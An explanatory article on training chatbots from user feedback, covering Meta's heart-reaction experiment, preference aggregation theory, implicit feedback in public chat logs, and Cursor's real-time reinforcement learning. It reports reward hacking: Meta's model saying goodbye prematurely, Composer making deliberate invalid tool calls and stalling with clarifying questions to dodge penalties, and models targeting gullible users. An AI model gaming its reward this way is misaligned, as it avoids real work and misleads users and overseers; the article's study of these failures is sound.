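In July 2025, Meta published how much weight it gave users' heart reactions in an experiment on its chatbot, Meta AI. OpenAI hasn't published the weight it gave the thumbs in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew that April. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Meta researchers trained three versions of one model, which differed only in how much the heart reactions counted, and tested them on live users.

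### Why the researchers chose hearts

A Meta AI user can press and hold an answer and choose a heart. The researchers wanted a signal that was easy to interpret, common enough to train on and related to long-term satisfaction. To check the link to satisfaction, they compared users' first-day reactions with whether they were still using Meta AI in the second week, adjusting for how much they used it at the start. When the share of answers with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds.

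These are only correlations. A cheerful person may give hearts and also come back, regardless of the answers. A thumbs down predicted leaving about as well as a heart predicted staying, but the researchers built their reward model on hearts alone. They had noticed that hearts tended to go to encouraging answers.

Users put a heart on only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, mostly when they treat it as a companion, ask for recommendations or get help with personal writing. They often use the heart to say goodbye. Ratings are scarce in other products too. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) covers nine weeks of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, in which 372 users rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. A missing rating is weak evidence of whether the user was satisfied. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of the user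 messages it analyzed, since people often end the conversation once they have what they want.

### What the reward model sees

The researchers built their reward model from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Each training example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer and a label, which was 1 if the answer received a heart and 0 if not. The model learned from these examples to estimate the probability that an answer would receive a heart, which the researchers call P[Love].

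Everything other than a heart counts as 0, so an answer that gets a thumbs down has the same label as one that the user read with satisfaction and closed without rating it. If the woman with the tablecloth had been using Meta AI, the nine paragraphs she received would have been labeled 0 after her thumbs down, as 999 in every 1,000 answers are anyway.

Her example would probably not have been in the training data. With hearts on only 0.1% of answers, a model could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting "no heart". The researchers therefore raised the share of hearts to 10%, or 100,000 of one million examples. This gave an answer with a heart about 111 times the weight of an answer without one. If they drew the examples at random and used each at most once, an answer without a heart had less than a 1% chance of being included.

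The reward model has no input that identifies the user, and the researchers worked with de-identified data. But ten turns of conversation can still reveal something about a person's taste. If someone writes in clipped phrases or asked for less chatter three messages ago, the reward model can use that evidence while it remains within the ten turns.

The researchers tested P[Love] on 5,000 later conversations. Given one answer with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Some of that success may come from recognizing the type of conversation, because hearts cluster around certain topics and goodbyes. That doesn't help a reward model in training, where it has to choose between two answers to the same message. The researchers also trained a reward model on single answers, labeled good or bad, from a public set of pairs that annotators had compared. It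 was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than a model trained on the pairs themselves. So single ratings can teach a model to rank answers, although annotators' labels are probably cleaner than hearts. P[Love] was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was likely to be useful only for tone and style.

### Three versions and a live test

The researchers then trained the chatbot, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt it wrote four answers, a reward model picked the best, and the training software adjusted the chatbot toward that answer, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. There were three reward models, each with its own set of prompts. One scored helpfulness and another safety, both trained on annotators' comparisons, and the third was P[Love]. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every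 version, while P[Love]'s weight was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. A round of training took 256 high-end processors one to two days. Meta can afford that for a model that everyone shares, but not for one person's preferences, although there are cheaper methods of training per user.

The researchers had already used P[Love] to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a 0.95 correlation with the changes in hearts during live tests, so Meta could use P[Love] to hold back a version that users would probably like less. But the researchers hadn't trained any of those ten versions to earn hearts, and a score can become less reliable once a model is trained to raise it.

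In the live A/B test, they assigned users at random to the three new versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million answers | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Gain in hearts | – | 9.7% | 28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
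| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% confidence interval for the gain is about 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and about 1% to 19% for the moderate version. The moderate version's interval is probably too narrow, because the researchers treated every prompt as independent even though the same person sends many prompts. A few users who give hearts freely could account for much of the difference.

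The heart-trained versions sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Answer length hardly changed, because the researchers had made sure that P[Love] depended little on length. The aggressive version's answers were 2% shorter than the baseline's. Any of the three versions would have given the woman with the tablecloth nine paragraphs, perhaps with a warmer ending.

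### What the extra hearts cost

The aggressive version's helpfulness score was 16% below the baseline's. Both heart-trained versions also broke safety rules slightly more often. One likely reason is that people seldom give a heart to a refusal, so P[Love] sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores. The researchers tried filtering such examples out of its training data, but this had little effect, so they relied on the separate safety reward instead.

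Training on hearts also led to *reward hacking*, which means raising the score used in training without doing what the score was meant to measure. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, because people often gave one at the end of a pleasant chat. The chatbot learned to say goodbye before the chat was over, with closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

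The researchers report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. But in one of their examples from the moderate version, the chatbot answers a greeting by telling the user it was nice chatting, so the two versions seem to differ in degree. The researchers suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, instead of adding the rewards together. That might prevent misplaced goodbyes, but the hearts still wouldn't represent any particular user.

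### From many users to one score

P[Love] has to give one number for an answer that different people would judge differently. Suppose the training data contains many examples of the same conversation *x* and answer *y*, and a fraction *p* of them have hearts. If the model predicts a probability *q*, its average training error is

−*p* log *q* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*).

The slope of this error is (*q* − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*)), which is zero when *q* = *p*. The best prediction is therefore the overall fraction of hearts, no matter who gave them. Written out by user, it is

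*p*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *w*ᵤ *p*ᵤ(*x*, *y*),

where *p*ᵤ is the probability that user *u* gives the answer a heart, and *w*ᵤ is that user's share of the data. Real conversations are almost never identical, so in practice the model averages over similar ones.

Take an invented case with two groups. People who supply 70% of the traffic give hearts to warm answers 0.30% of the time and to terse ones 0.05% of the time. The other 30%, including the woman with the tablecloth, give hearts to warm answers 0.02% of the time and to terse ones 0.20% of the time. The averages are

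warm: 0.7 × 0.30% + 0.3 × 0.02% = 0.216%

terse: 0.7 × 0.05% + 0.3 × 0.20% = 0.095%.

Warm answers score higher, so training makes them more common for both groups, even though the minority is ten times as likely to give a heart to a terse one. Weighting hearts 111 times as heavily, as Meta did, raises the scores to about 19% for warm answers and 10% for terse ones, but warm answers still score higher.

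In this example, the minority loses partly because it is smaller and partly because people who like warmth give more hearts. If the two groups were equally large, warm answers would still win, by 0.16% to 0.125%. The terse group would need about 58% of the traffic to win. People who rarely react to anything have little influence on such a score, even if there are many of them.

If the software knew which group each user belonged to, it could give everyone the style they prefer and earn hearts on 0.27% of answers, a quarter more than if it were warm to everyone. A company that wants hearts therefore has a reason to personalize. The ten turns of history already allow some of this. Among conversations that begin with curt messages, the terse group might supply 80% of the traffic, in which case terse answers would earn hearts 0.17% of the time and warm answers 0.076%.

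Training can also turn a modest majority into near uniformity. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, gives the formula for an idealized version of reinforcement learning. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's score and *β* is the strength of the training. Suppose the chatbot starts with warm and terse answers equally likely, and the scores are those above, 19% for warm and 10% for terse. With *β* = 10, about 73% of its answers end up warm, close to the majority's share of the traffic. With *β* = 30, about 95% do. Researchers call this narrowing "preference collapse". Meta's procedure was different, but its aggressive version also followed the score further than its moderate one did.

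Each group's share of the data can also shift over time. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) simulates users who tend to choose the chatbot closest to their politics, while each chatbot moves toward the average feedback of the people who chose it. The same could happen with tone. If a third of the terse group gave up on a chatbot that had become too warm, the group's share of the next round of data would fall from 30% to 22%, and its preferences would have even less influence.

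### Hidden context

The underlying problem is older than Meta's experiment. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the day of the week or the standard the rater had in mind.

They imagine a chatbot for college applicants that asks its customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. As an invented example, if 80% of students lose one point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain ten, mentioning it is worth 1.2 points per student on average, even though four out of five ratings are negative.

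Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on pairs of answers, the usual method with paid annotators, ranks answers by their *Borda count*, named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to one of the alternatives. It measures how often people prefer an answer, but not how much they care. More data doesn't help, because populations with different average benefits can produce the same comparisons. The method does rank answers by average benefit when people disagree about every answer to a similar degree, but it can fail when some answers divide people more than others.

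This theorem doesn't cover P[Love], which was trained on single answers with yes-or-no labels and therefore estimates a true average. But that average measures only how often users click the heart, so a heart from a student who has just found out how to pay for college counts as much as a heart for a friendly goodbye. Strong feelings matter only if they make people more likely to click. The theorem does apply to Meta's helpfulness reward model, to the extent that its annotators disagreed.

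Comparisons can even favor an answer that nobody much wants. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader. One type loves long summaries, another loves short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium length. On average, readers value both long and short summaries more than medium ones. But if everyone always picks whichever of two summaries they like better, medium beats both short and long by two votes to one. A chatbot trained on those votes would write medium-length summaries, and two-thirds of its readers would be dissatisfied.

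### Reward models that represent disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores, with a probability for each, instead of a single number. They tested it on a data set in which some raters had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without telling the model which standard applied. They then used the new models and an ordinary reward model to score pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. The ordinary model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. The best of the new models did so 13% of the time when the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its range, which penalizes answers that divide the raters. It recognized helpful answers with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

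Knowing that people disagree can thus make a chatbot more cautious. But a wide range of scores for a nine-paragraph answer would show only that some people like such answers and others don't, not whether the person asking about candle wax likes them.

Later models describe the disagreement in more detail. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) presents a model whose distribution of scores for an answer can have several peaks, and finds multiple peaks more often on answers that divided human raters. According to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), comparisons alone cannot determine both the average and the spread of the scores, so the paper adds rough quality labels. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) replaces the single reward model with a small set of models that together reproduce the splits in the data, and does not require data on who gave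 which rating.

Halpern and colleagues say a product could use such a set to show answers in several styles, alternate between them, or pick the reward model that best fits a preference the user has stated. Only the last would reliably give the woman short answers, and it requires her to say that she wants them. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) objects that a range of scores doesn't reveal the hidden context, and similarly proposes making that context explicit, by having someone specify it or by inferring it. For a chatbot, this could be done by adding a line such as "prefers short answers" to the reward model's input.

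Developers could also learn more by tracking which ratings came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues show that pairing each comparison with another from the same rater is enough to improve training. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions, developers can learn how tastes are distributed in the population from two comparisons per person, but not from one. Both methods need only a code that links each person's ratings, not the person's name.

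Even with the link, each person supplies very little data. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a data set from January 2024 with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each.

### The case for averaging

If one model has to serve everyone, averaging is hard to avoid. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a weighted average is the only way to combine people's rewards that gives a consistent answer about which model is best. Equal weights are the natural choice, because unequal ones require a reason to count some people more than others. Shirali and colleagues add that a universal model may be preferable where truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

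Averaging also limits how much one person can affect everybody else. A user who supplies a share *w* of the relevant data can move the average by at most *w*. If 2,000 users have each rated one similar answer, a single false rating changes the score by no more than 0.05 percentage points. But someone who rates a thousand answers has a thousand times the influence of someone who rates one, and Meta's extra weight on hearts would increase that person's influence further. A company can limit the number of ratings per account, but to do so it has to know, at least temporarily, which account each rating came from.

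More elaborate ways of combining preferences can be easier to manipulate. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyzed a method that estimates several raters' preferences and tries to maximize their average satisfaction. In the worst case, one dishonest rater could make the result almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that no rater, including the dishonest one, really cared about. They also proved that with *k* raters, any method under which nobody ever gains by lying may achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible satisfaction. Their proposed method takes the median of the raters' estimated preferences, which limits the effect of extreme ones and, under some further assumptions, makes lying nearly pointless. These results apply to a known group of raters who each judge many answers, whereas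 hearts come from millions of people who each leave one occasionally.

Adapting a chatbot to each user's clicks would also carry risks for that user. Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings, and the chatbots learned to single out the gullible users. The researchers expect such problems to get worse if each user has a separately trained model. They warn that people could, even unintentionally, train a chatbot into harmful behavior that appears only in their own conversations. Averaging ratings over all users at least gives the company one pattern of behavior to test.

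One person's hearts are also a noisy signal. Suppose Meta wanted to learn the woman's taste from her hearts alone, and she reacts like the terse group in the example, hearting 0.20% of terse answers and 0.02% of warm ones. By a standard calculation, Meta would need about 5,300 answers of each style to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 answers a day, that would take about a year and a half. Ten thousand people like her would supply about the same evidence by asking one question each.

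## Public chat logs: how much a complaint tells the model

A thumbs down on a 300-word answer could mean that the answer is false, has the wrong length or tone, or only explains why the chatbot won't help. Each of these problems calls for a different change to the model. The answer may also be right and the user mistaken, in which case the model doesn't need to change.

A typed complaint helps narrow down what went wrong. For *WildFeedback* (2024), Shi, Wang and colleagues had annotators label the reasons for dissatisfaction in 50 ChatGPT conversations. Half of the complaints asked for a revision or repeated the request, 19% pointed out a factual error, 7% concerned style (including length), and 6% asked for more detail. If thumbs downs have a similar mix of causes, a developer who responded to all of them by shortening answers would correct no factual errors and would make the answers worse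 for people who wanted more detail.

An up-or-down click carries at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. The annotators chose from nine possible reasons and used eight. As a rough measure of what the click leaves out, identifying the right reason takes another −Σ *p* log₂ *p* ≈ 2.2 bits on average, where *p* is each reason's share. That is more than twice what the click can carry.

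### Two collections of real conversations

Companies rarely publish their users' ratings, so outside researchers search public chat logs for *implicit feedback*, a user's judgment inferred from behavior or follow-up messages rather than a rating. Most of this evidence comes from two collections of logs.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built *WildChat* by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without an account, to people who agreed to share their chats. The first full release holds 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses, dated April 2023 through April 2024. About 41% had more than one exchange. In a sample of English conversations, 62% opened with a request for writing help and 7% with a request about coding.

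*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, contains a million conversations with 25 models from April to August 2023. They took place on a website where people could talk to one model or compare two side by side. Most users were "LLM hobbyists and researchers", and coding was the largest topic. Almost half of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, an early open model. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for exploring this log and WildChat, found more creative writing in WildChat, including a cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A complaint in LMSYS-Chat-1M is therefore more likely than one in WildChat to come from somebody testing a model rather than somebody who needed the answer.

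Neither release includes ratings, but Zheng and colleagues did collect votes on their website. They trained a small Llama model on 39,000 upvoted conversations with open models, and it scored 5.86 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that people wrote to test chatbots. The same model scored 6.03 when trained instead on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, chosen without regard to votes. The upvoted set contained less text, which may explain some of the gap, but Zheng and colleagues attribute it to the quality of the open models' answers. Developers can use votes to find a weak model's better answers, but only among the answers it gave.

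### How often users comment on an answer

For *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and kept 223 after removing offensive and non-English ones. They found feedback in 77 of the 223, about a third. Later estimates of that share range from an eighth to more than half.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Share with feedback |
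|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, by hand | 223 LMSYS conversations | 35% |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, by software | 1,000 multi-turn conversations from each log | 45% (LMSYS), 49% (WildChat) |
| Shi and colleagues | 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations | 12.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Later user messages in 109 conversations | More than half |
| Peng and colleagues | 10,000 follow-up messages in WildChat | 18% |

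Much of the spread comes from differences in how feedback is defined. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found 101 pieces of feedback in their 77 conversations, but 37 were rephrased requests and 24 were requests for clarification. Only nine were positive. If the woman with the tablecloth had asked "Does that work on linen too?", one researcher might count the question as a sign that the first answer left something out, and another as a new question. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) took the second view and told their labeling model to treat a follow-up without clear praise or criticism as neutral. The model classified 82% of messages as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive.

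Counting conversations also gives higher figures than counting messages. If 18% of follow-ups contain feedback, a conversation with three follow-ups has a 1 − 0.82³ ≈ 45% chance of containing at least one piece of feedback, assuming the messages are independent. Peng and colleagues' 18% is thus compatible with the much larger share of conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues found feedback.

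The measured share of feedback also depends on which conversations are counted. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled every user message after the first and found feedback in more than half of these later messages. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback in the LMSYS conversations they used, and they had only 34 conversations from WildChat. The counts in the paper also don't quite add up, so its shares are rough. Shi and colleagues' 12.8% excludes conversations with a single question, in which nobody could have typed a complaint about the answer. If about 41% of WildChat conversations are longer than that, the share of all conversations with typed feedback is closer to 5%.

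Finally, the software that finds feedback makes many mistakes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' method flagged 134 passages in the conversations they had read. It was right about 58 of them and missed 43 of the 101 real cases. GPT-4, which Shi and colleagues used, was right about 83% of the complaints it flagged but found only 48% of all complaints, so the 12.8% figure may be too low. Shi and colleagues' human annotators also disagreed about whether a message expressed dissatisfaction, scoring 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

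All these figures are far above the 0.1% of Meta AI's answers that received a heart. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that negative messages outnumber positive ones because correcting a chatbot can get the user a better answer immediately, while thanking it is less useful.

### When training on complaints helped

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained models on 8,448 answers that had drawn positive feedback. A human judge preferred the trained version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to the raw model in 77% of comparisons. But the raw model had never been trained to hold a conversation. With GPT-4 as the judge, a version trained on random chats beat the raw model 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the version trained on chats with positive feedback. Most of the gain therefore came from learning to chat, and little from the users' approval.

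Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize each complaint as a preference, such as a wish for concise and direct answers, and write a new answer to match. They then trained smaller models to favor the new answer over the one that had drawn the complaint. On test questions from the same source, a Llama 3 model trained this way beat one trained on GPT-4's own judgments in 45.5% of comparisons and lost in 38.8%.

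Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether the wording of a complaint adds anything. They had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write replacements for answers that had drawn complaints, first given only the original request, then given the rejected answer and the complaint as well. As a control, it wrote new answers to randomly chosen requests. A separate method used only whether the feedback was positive or negative, much as thumbs would, making answers with positive feedback more likely and those with negative feedback less likely.

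The table gives their results for Vicuna-7B, trained on material from WildChat. WildBench consists of longer, harder questions from real users. Higher scores are better on both tests.

| Training material | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Original answers, with direction of feedback only | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
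| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

The complaints helped a good deal on MT-Bench but hurt on WildBench. Across two models and both logs, answers written with the complaint in view beat the random control on MT-Bench in three of four cases and did worse than it on WildBench in all four. The direction of the feedback alone helped Vicuna little but improved Mistral in most tests.

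Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's questions already specify what the user wants. A model trained to anticipate unspoken wishes may follow such instructions less closely. In another experiment that supports this, they had a reward model compare the two kinds of new answer to WildChat requests. It preferred the answer written with the complaint in view 44% of the time when given both the request and the complaint, but only 9% of the time when given the request alone.

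The same could happen with the tablecloth. Almost anyone who has read "two sentences please" would choose the two-sentence answer, but someone who sees only the question about candle wax may well prefer a fuller one. When the next person asks that question, a shared model receives only the question, so training on her complaint would teach it to give short answers to people who never asked for them.

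Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised the chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused.

### How WildReward filters complaints

Peng and colleagues tried to remove such noise before training. They started with a larger version of WildChat, which has 4.8 million conversations, and kept only those in English and Chinese. They also removed requests that needed images, web searches or outside documents, and conversations longer than 20 turns. They then had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b sort each follow-up message into one of five levels: rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement or clear satisfaction. They told it to choose neutral unless there was strong evidence for another level.

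The researchers next counted a neutral message as positive if it came within two turns of a positive one and closely resembled it in meaning. This added about 12,000 examples and increased the positive set by 29%. In a check of 20 cases, the assumption held in 90%.

The researchers then dealt with complaints about refusals. If a user asks for help with a crime and objects when the chatbot refuses, the complaint is sincere but the refusal was right. The labeling model checked whether the chatbot had refused and whether the request was harmful, and the researchers corrected about 572 cases in which both were true. Discarding the remaining neutral messages left 186,000 examples.

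The reward model learned to place an answer on a scale from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction). For each answer it estimates the probability *P* that the label *y* is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is

*R* = 1 + *P*(*y* > 1) + *P*(*y* > 2) + *P*(*y* > 3).

For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6. Unlike a thumb, this scale distinguishes an answer that needs correction from one the user rejects outright.

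The larger of the two reward models did well where style can mislead. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two answers, it was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. On another test, RewardBench, it scored 86.0%, below seven of the eight. Peng and colleagues also used their reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B, which raised its average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 using a conventional reward model. Filtered complaints can therefore improve a shared model, although Liu and colleagues' simpler use of complaints had mixed results.

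The 572 corrected cases made up about 0.3% of the data but had a large effect. The researchers' smaller reward model scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer in 90.4% of tests when trained with the correction, but in only 28.5% without it. Correcting for bad complaints can also make a model too cautious, a drawback the researchers don't discuss. On harmless requests, the correction reduced how often the reward model scored the helpful answer above a refusal from 97% to 72%.

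Peng and colleagues also found that the same amount of data from ten times as many users produced a better reward model. That favors pooling many people's complaints over collecting more from each person. But WildChat identifies users only by their IP addresses, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in conversations and addresses in the later part of the dataset's larger version. It therefore excluded everything from September 2024 onward and treats results about individual users with caution.

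### Why a sincere complaint may not count

A developer can believe that a user is dissatisfied and still have good reason not to train on the complaint, most clearly when the complaint is about a refusal. Other researchers avoid the problem by dropping such conversations. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), for instance, excluded WildChat conversations that consisted only of a refusal, or were tagged as adversarial or explicit, before drawing its sample of 100,000.

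A mistaken user is harder to detect, because someone who insists that a correct sum is wrong writes much the same message as someone who has found a real error. WildReward's labeling model classified such messages by what the user wrote. The pipeline has a check for refusals but no similar one for factual corrections. To add one, a developer would have to work out the right answer independently, which would make the complaint mostly unnecessary.

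Complaints about taste are different because the user can't be wrong about them. To build a test set, Peng and colleagues reviewed about 1,000 rated answers by hand and separated complaints about objectively poor answers from those that reflected personal preference. They marked the preference complaints as noise and removed them, but only from the test set, so complaints about taste could still have entered the training data. However, developers use such a test to decide whether a reward model works, and this one didn't measure how well the model predicted what a particular person likes.

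Shi and colleagues made a similar choice. They sorted the requests and preferences in their test data into 70 groups and kept the ten preferences in each group that were most like the others. After removing duplicates and nonsense, they had 540 examples. They said they wanted to learn what most people prefer rather than fit "a specific individual". If most people who asked about household chores wanted more detail, a request for a two-sentence answer would probably have been left out.

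The developer could leave out the woman's complaint even if it passed every check for sincerity and clarity. The developer needs to know what most people want from an answer about candle wax, and her message is weak evidence of that, even though it is good evidence of what she wants.

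## Cursor's coding assistant: fast updates that are still shared

A ChatGPT user may wait months for a model that reflects her rating, if OpenAI trains on it at all. In March 2026, the developers of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, reported that they could release an improved version of Composer, their own coding model, as often as every five hours. If delay is the main reason ratings often fail to change a chatbot's behavior for the user who gave them, Cursor should do much better.

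Composer is an agent. When a developer asks it to fix a bug, it reads files, runs commands and changes code over many steps. Cursor learns from what developers do with the result, so they don't have to click a thumb. The work on fast updates took place before the editor was renamed Grok Build on November 30, 2026 (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

### Tab: a reward from one keystroke

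Cursor first tried fast updates on Tab, its autocomplete model, which predicts a developer's next change and suggests it. The developer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 the model handled more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If *p* is the chance that the developer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

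0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

A model trained to maximize this reward will show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion. Because the reward comes directly from the keystroke, Cursor doesn't need a reward model to predict what people like.

The training software then adjusts the weights in the direction given by the average of

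*R* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*),

where *s* is the state of the code, *a* is the suggestion, π is the probability the model gave it, and *R* is the reward. The ∇ term is the direction that makes the suggestion more likely. An accepted suggestion moves the weights that way, and a rejected one moves them the opposite way.

This formula is correct only if the suggestions came from the model being updated, so Cursor needs reactions to the new model after each update. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting those reactions took 1.5 to 2 hours. The cycle is short to keep the training accurate, not to give any one developer a quick response.

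The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming the same amount of work, developers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the gain came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

Keystrokes can still be misleading evidence of whether a suggestion was good. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an outside team's copy of the method. Its software recorded a rejection when the developer edited something else or didn't press Tab within ten seconds, so a good suggestion could be marked as rejected because the developer's phone rang. The team had too few real users for a test, so it had an AI model score the suggestions instead. A small model's score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, which is encouraging for the training method but is little evidence of how well it works with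 real developers.

### How a reaction becomes a new Composer

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a similar loop for the larger model. Software in the editor records how developers respond to the current checkpoint. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions, converts the responses into rewards and uses them to adjust all the weights. It then tests the updated model and releases it if nothing important has become worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

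The tests include CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' coding sessions. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the median task requires changes to 181 lines of code and has a description of only 390 characters. Cursor depends heavily on such tests because five hours leave little time for the long conversations that OpenAI's staff have with a candidate model.

The loop refines a model that has already learned to code. Composer 2, for example, started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trained it further on code and then on simulated coding sessions, with rewards for correct, concise and well-structured solutions.

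In a simulation, the training software can have the model attempt the same problem several times and compare the results, but a real developer normally judges only one attempt. If the developer rejects an edit, it may have been bad, or the task may have been too hard for any version of the model. Because real reactions are a noisy signal, Jackson and colleagues need large batches of them to improve the model.

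Cursor hasn't published its full list of rewarded behaviors or their weights, but it reports tracking whether Composer's edit stays in the code and whether the developer sends a dissatisfied follow-up message. Both are implicit feedback. Cursor doesn't explain how long an edit has to stay in the code or how its software recognizes dissatisfaction, which the studies of public chat logs found is error-prone.

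### What the A/B test measured

Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5 among people using Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model. Edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

These figures come from the company, which gives no margin of error or number of participating developers and doesn't say whether the first two are relative changes or percentage points. If the training rewarded the same two behaviors, the test also has the weakness of OpenAI's A/B tests, which counted the thumbs that the model had trained on.

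The figures are also averages. If they are relative changes, and one request in ten used to end in a dissatisfied follow-up, a developer who made 1,000 requests would send 97 such follow-ups instead of 100, and probably wouldn't notice. Some developers may even have been worse off. If edits persisted 4% more often for four-fifths of developers and 4.6% less often for the rest, the average gain would still be 2.28%, provided both groups started at the same rate.

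### Two faults in the reward

Real-time training also led to reward hacking. Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a real attempt has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, whereas a broken call originally brought no reward or penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

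The other fault was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Engineers noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function until the share was stable, but they don't describe the change.

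In both cases, Composer could avoid a penalty by not doing the work. Tab's reward is also zero when it does nothing, but this is deliberate because a doubtful suggestion is better left out. A user who asks Composer to fix a bug needs it to attempt the fix.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users notice when their work isn't getting done. They write that if the reward "truly captures what users want", raising it leads to a better model.

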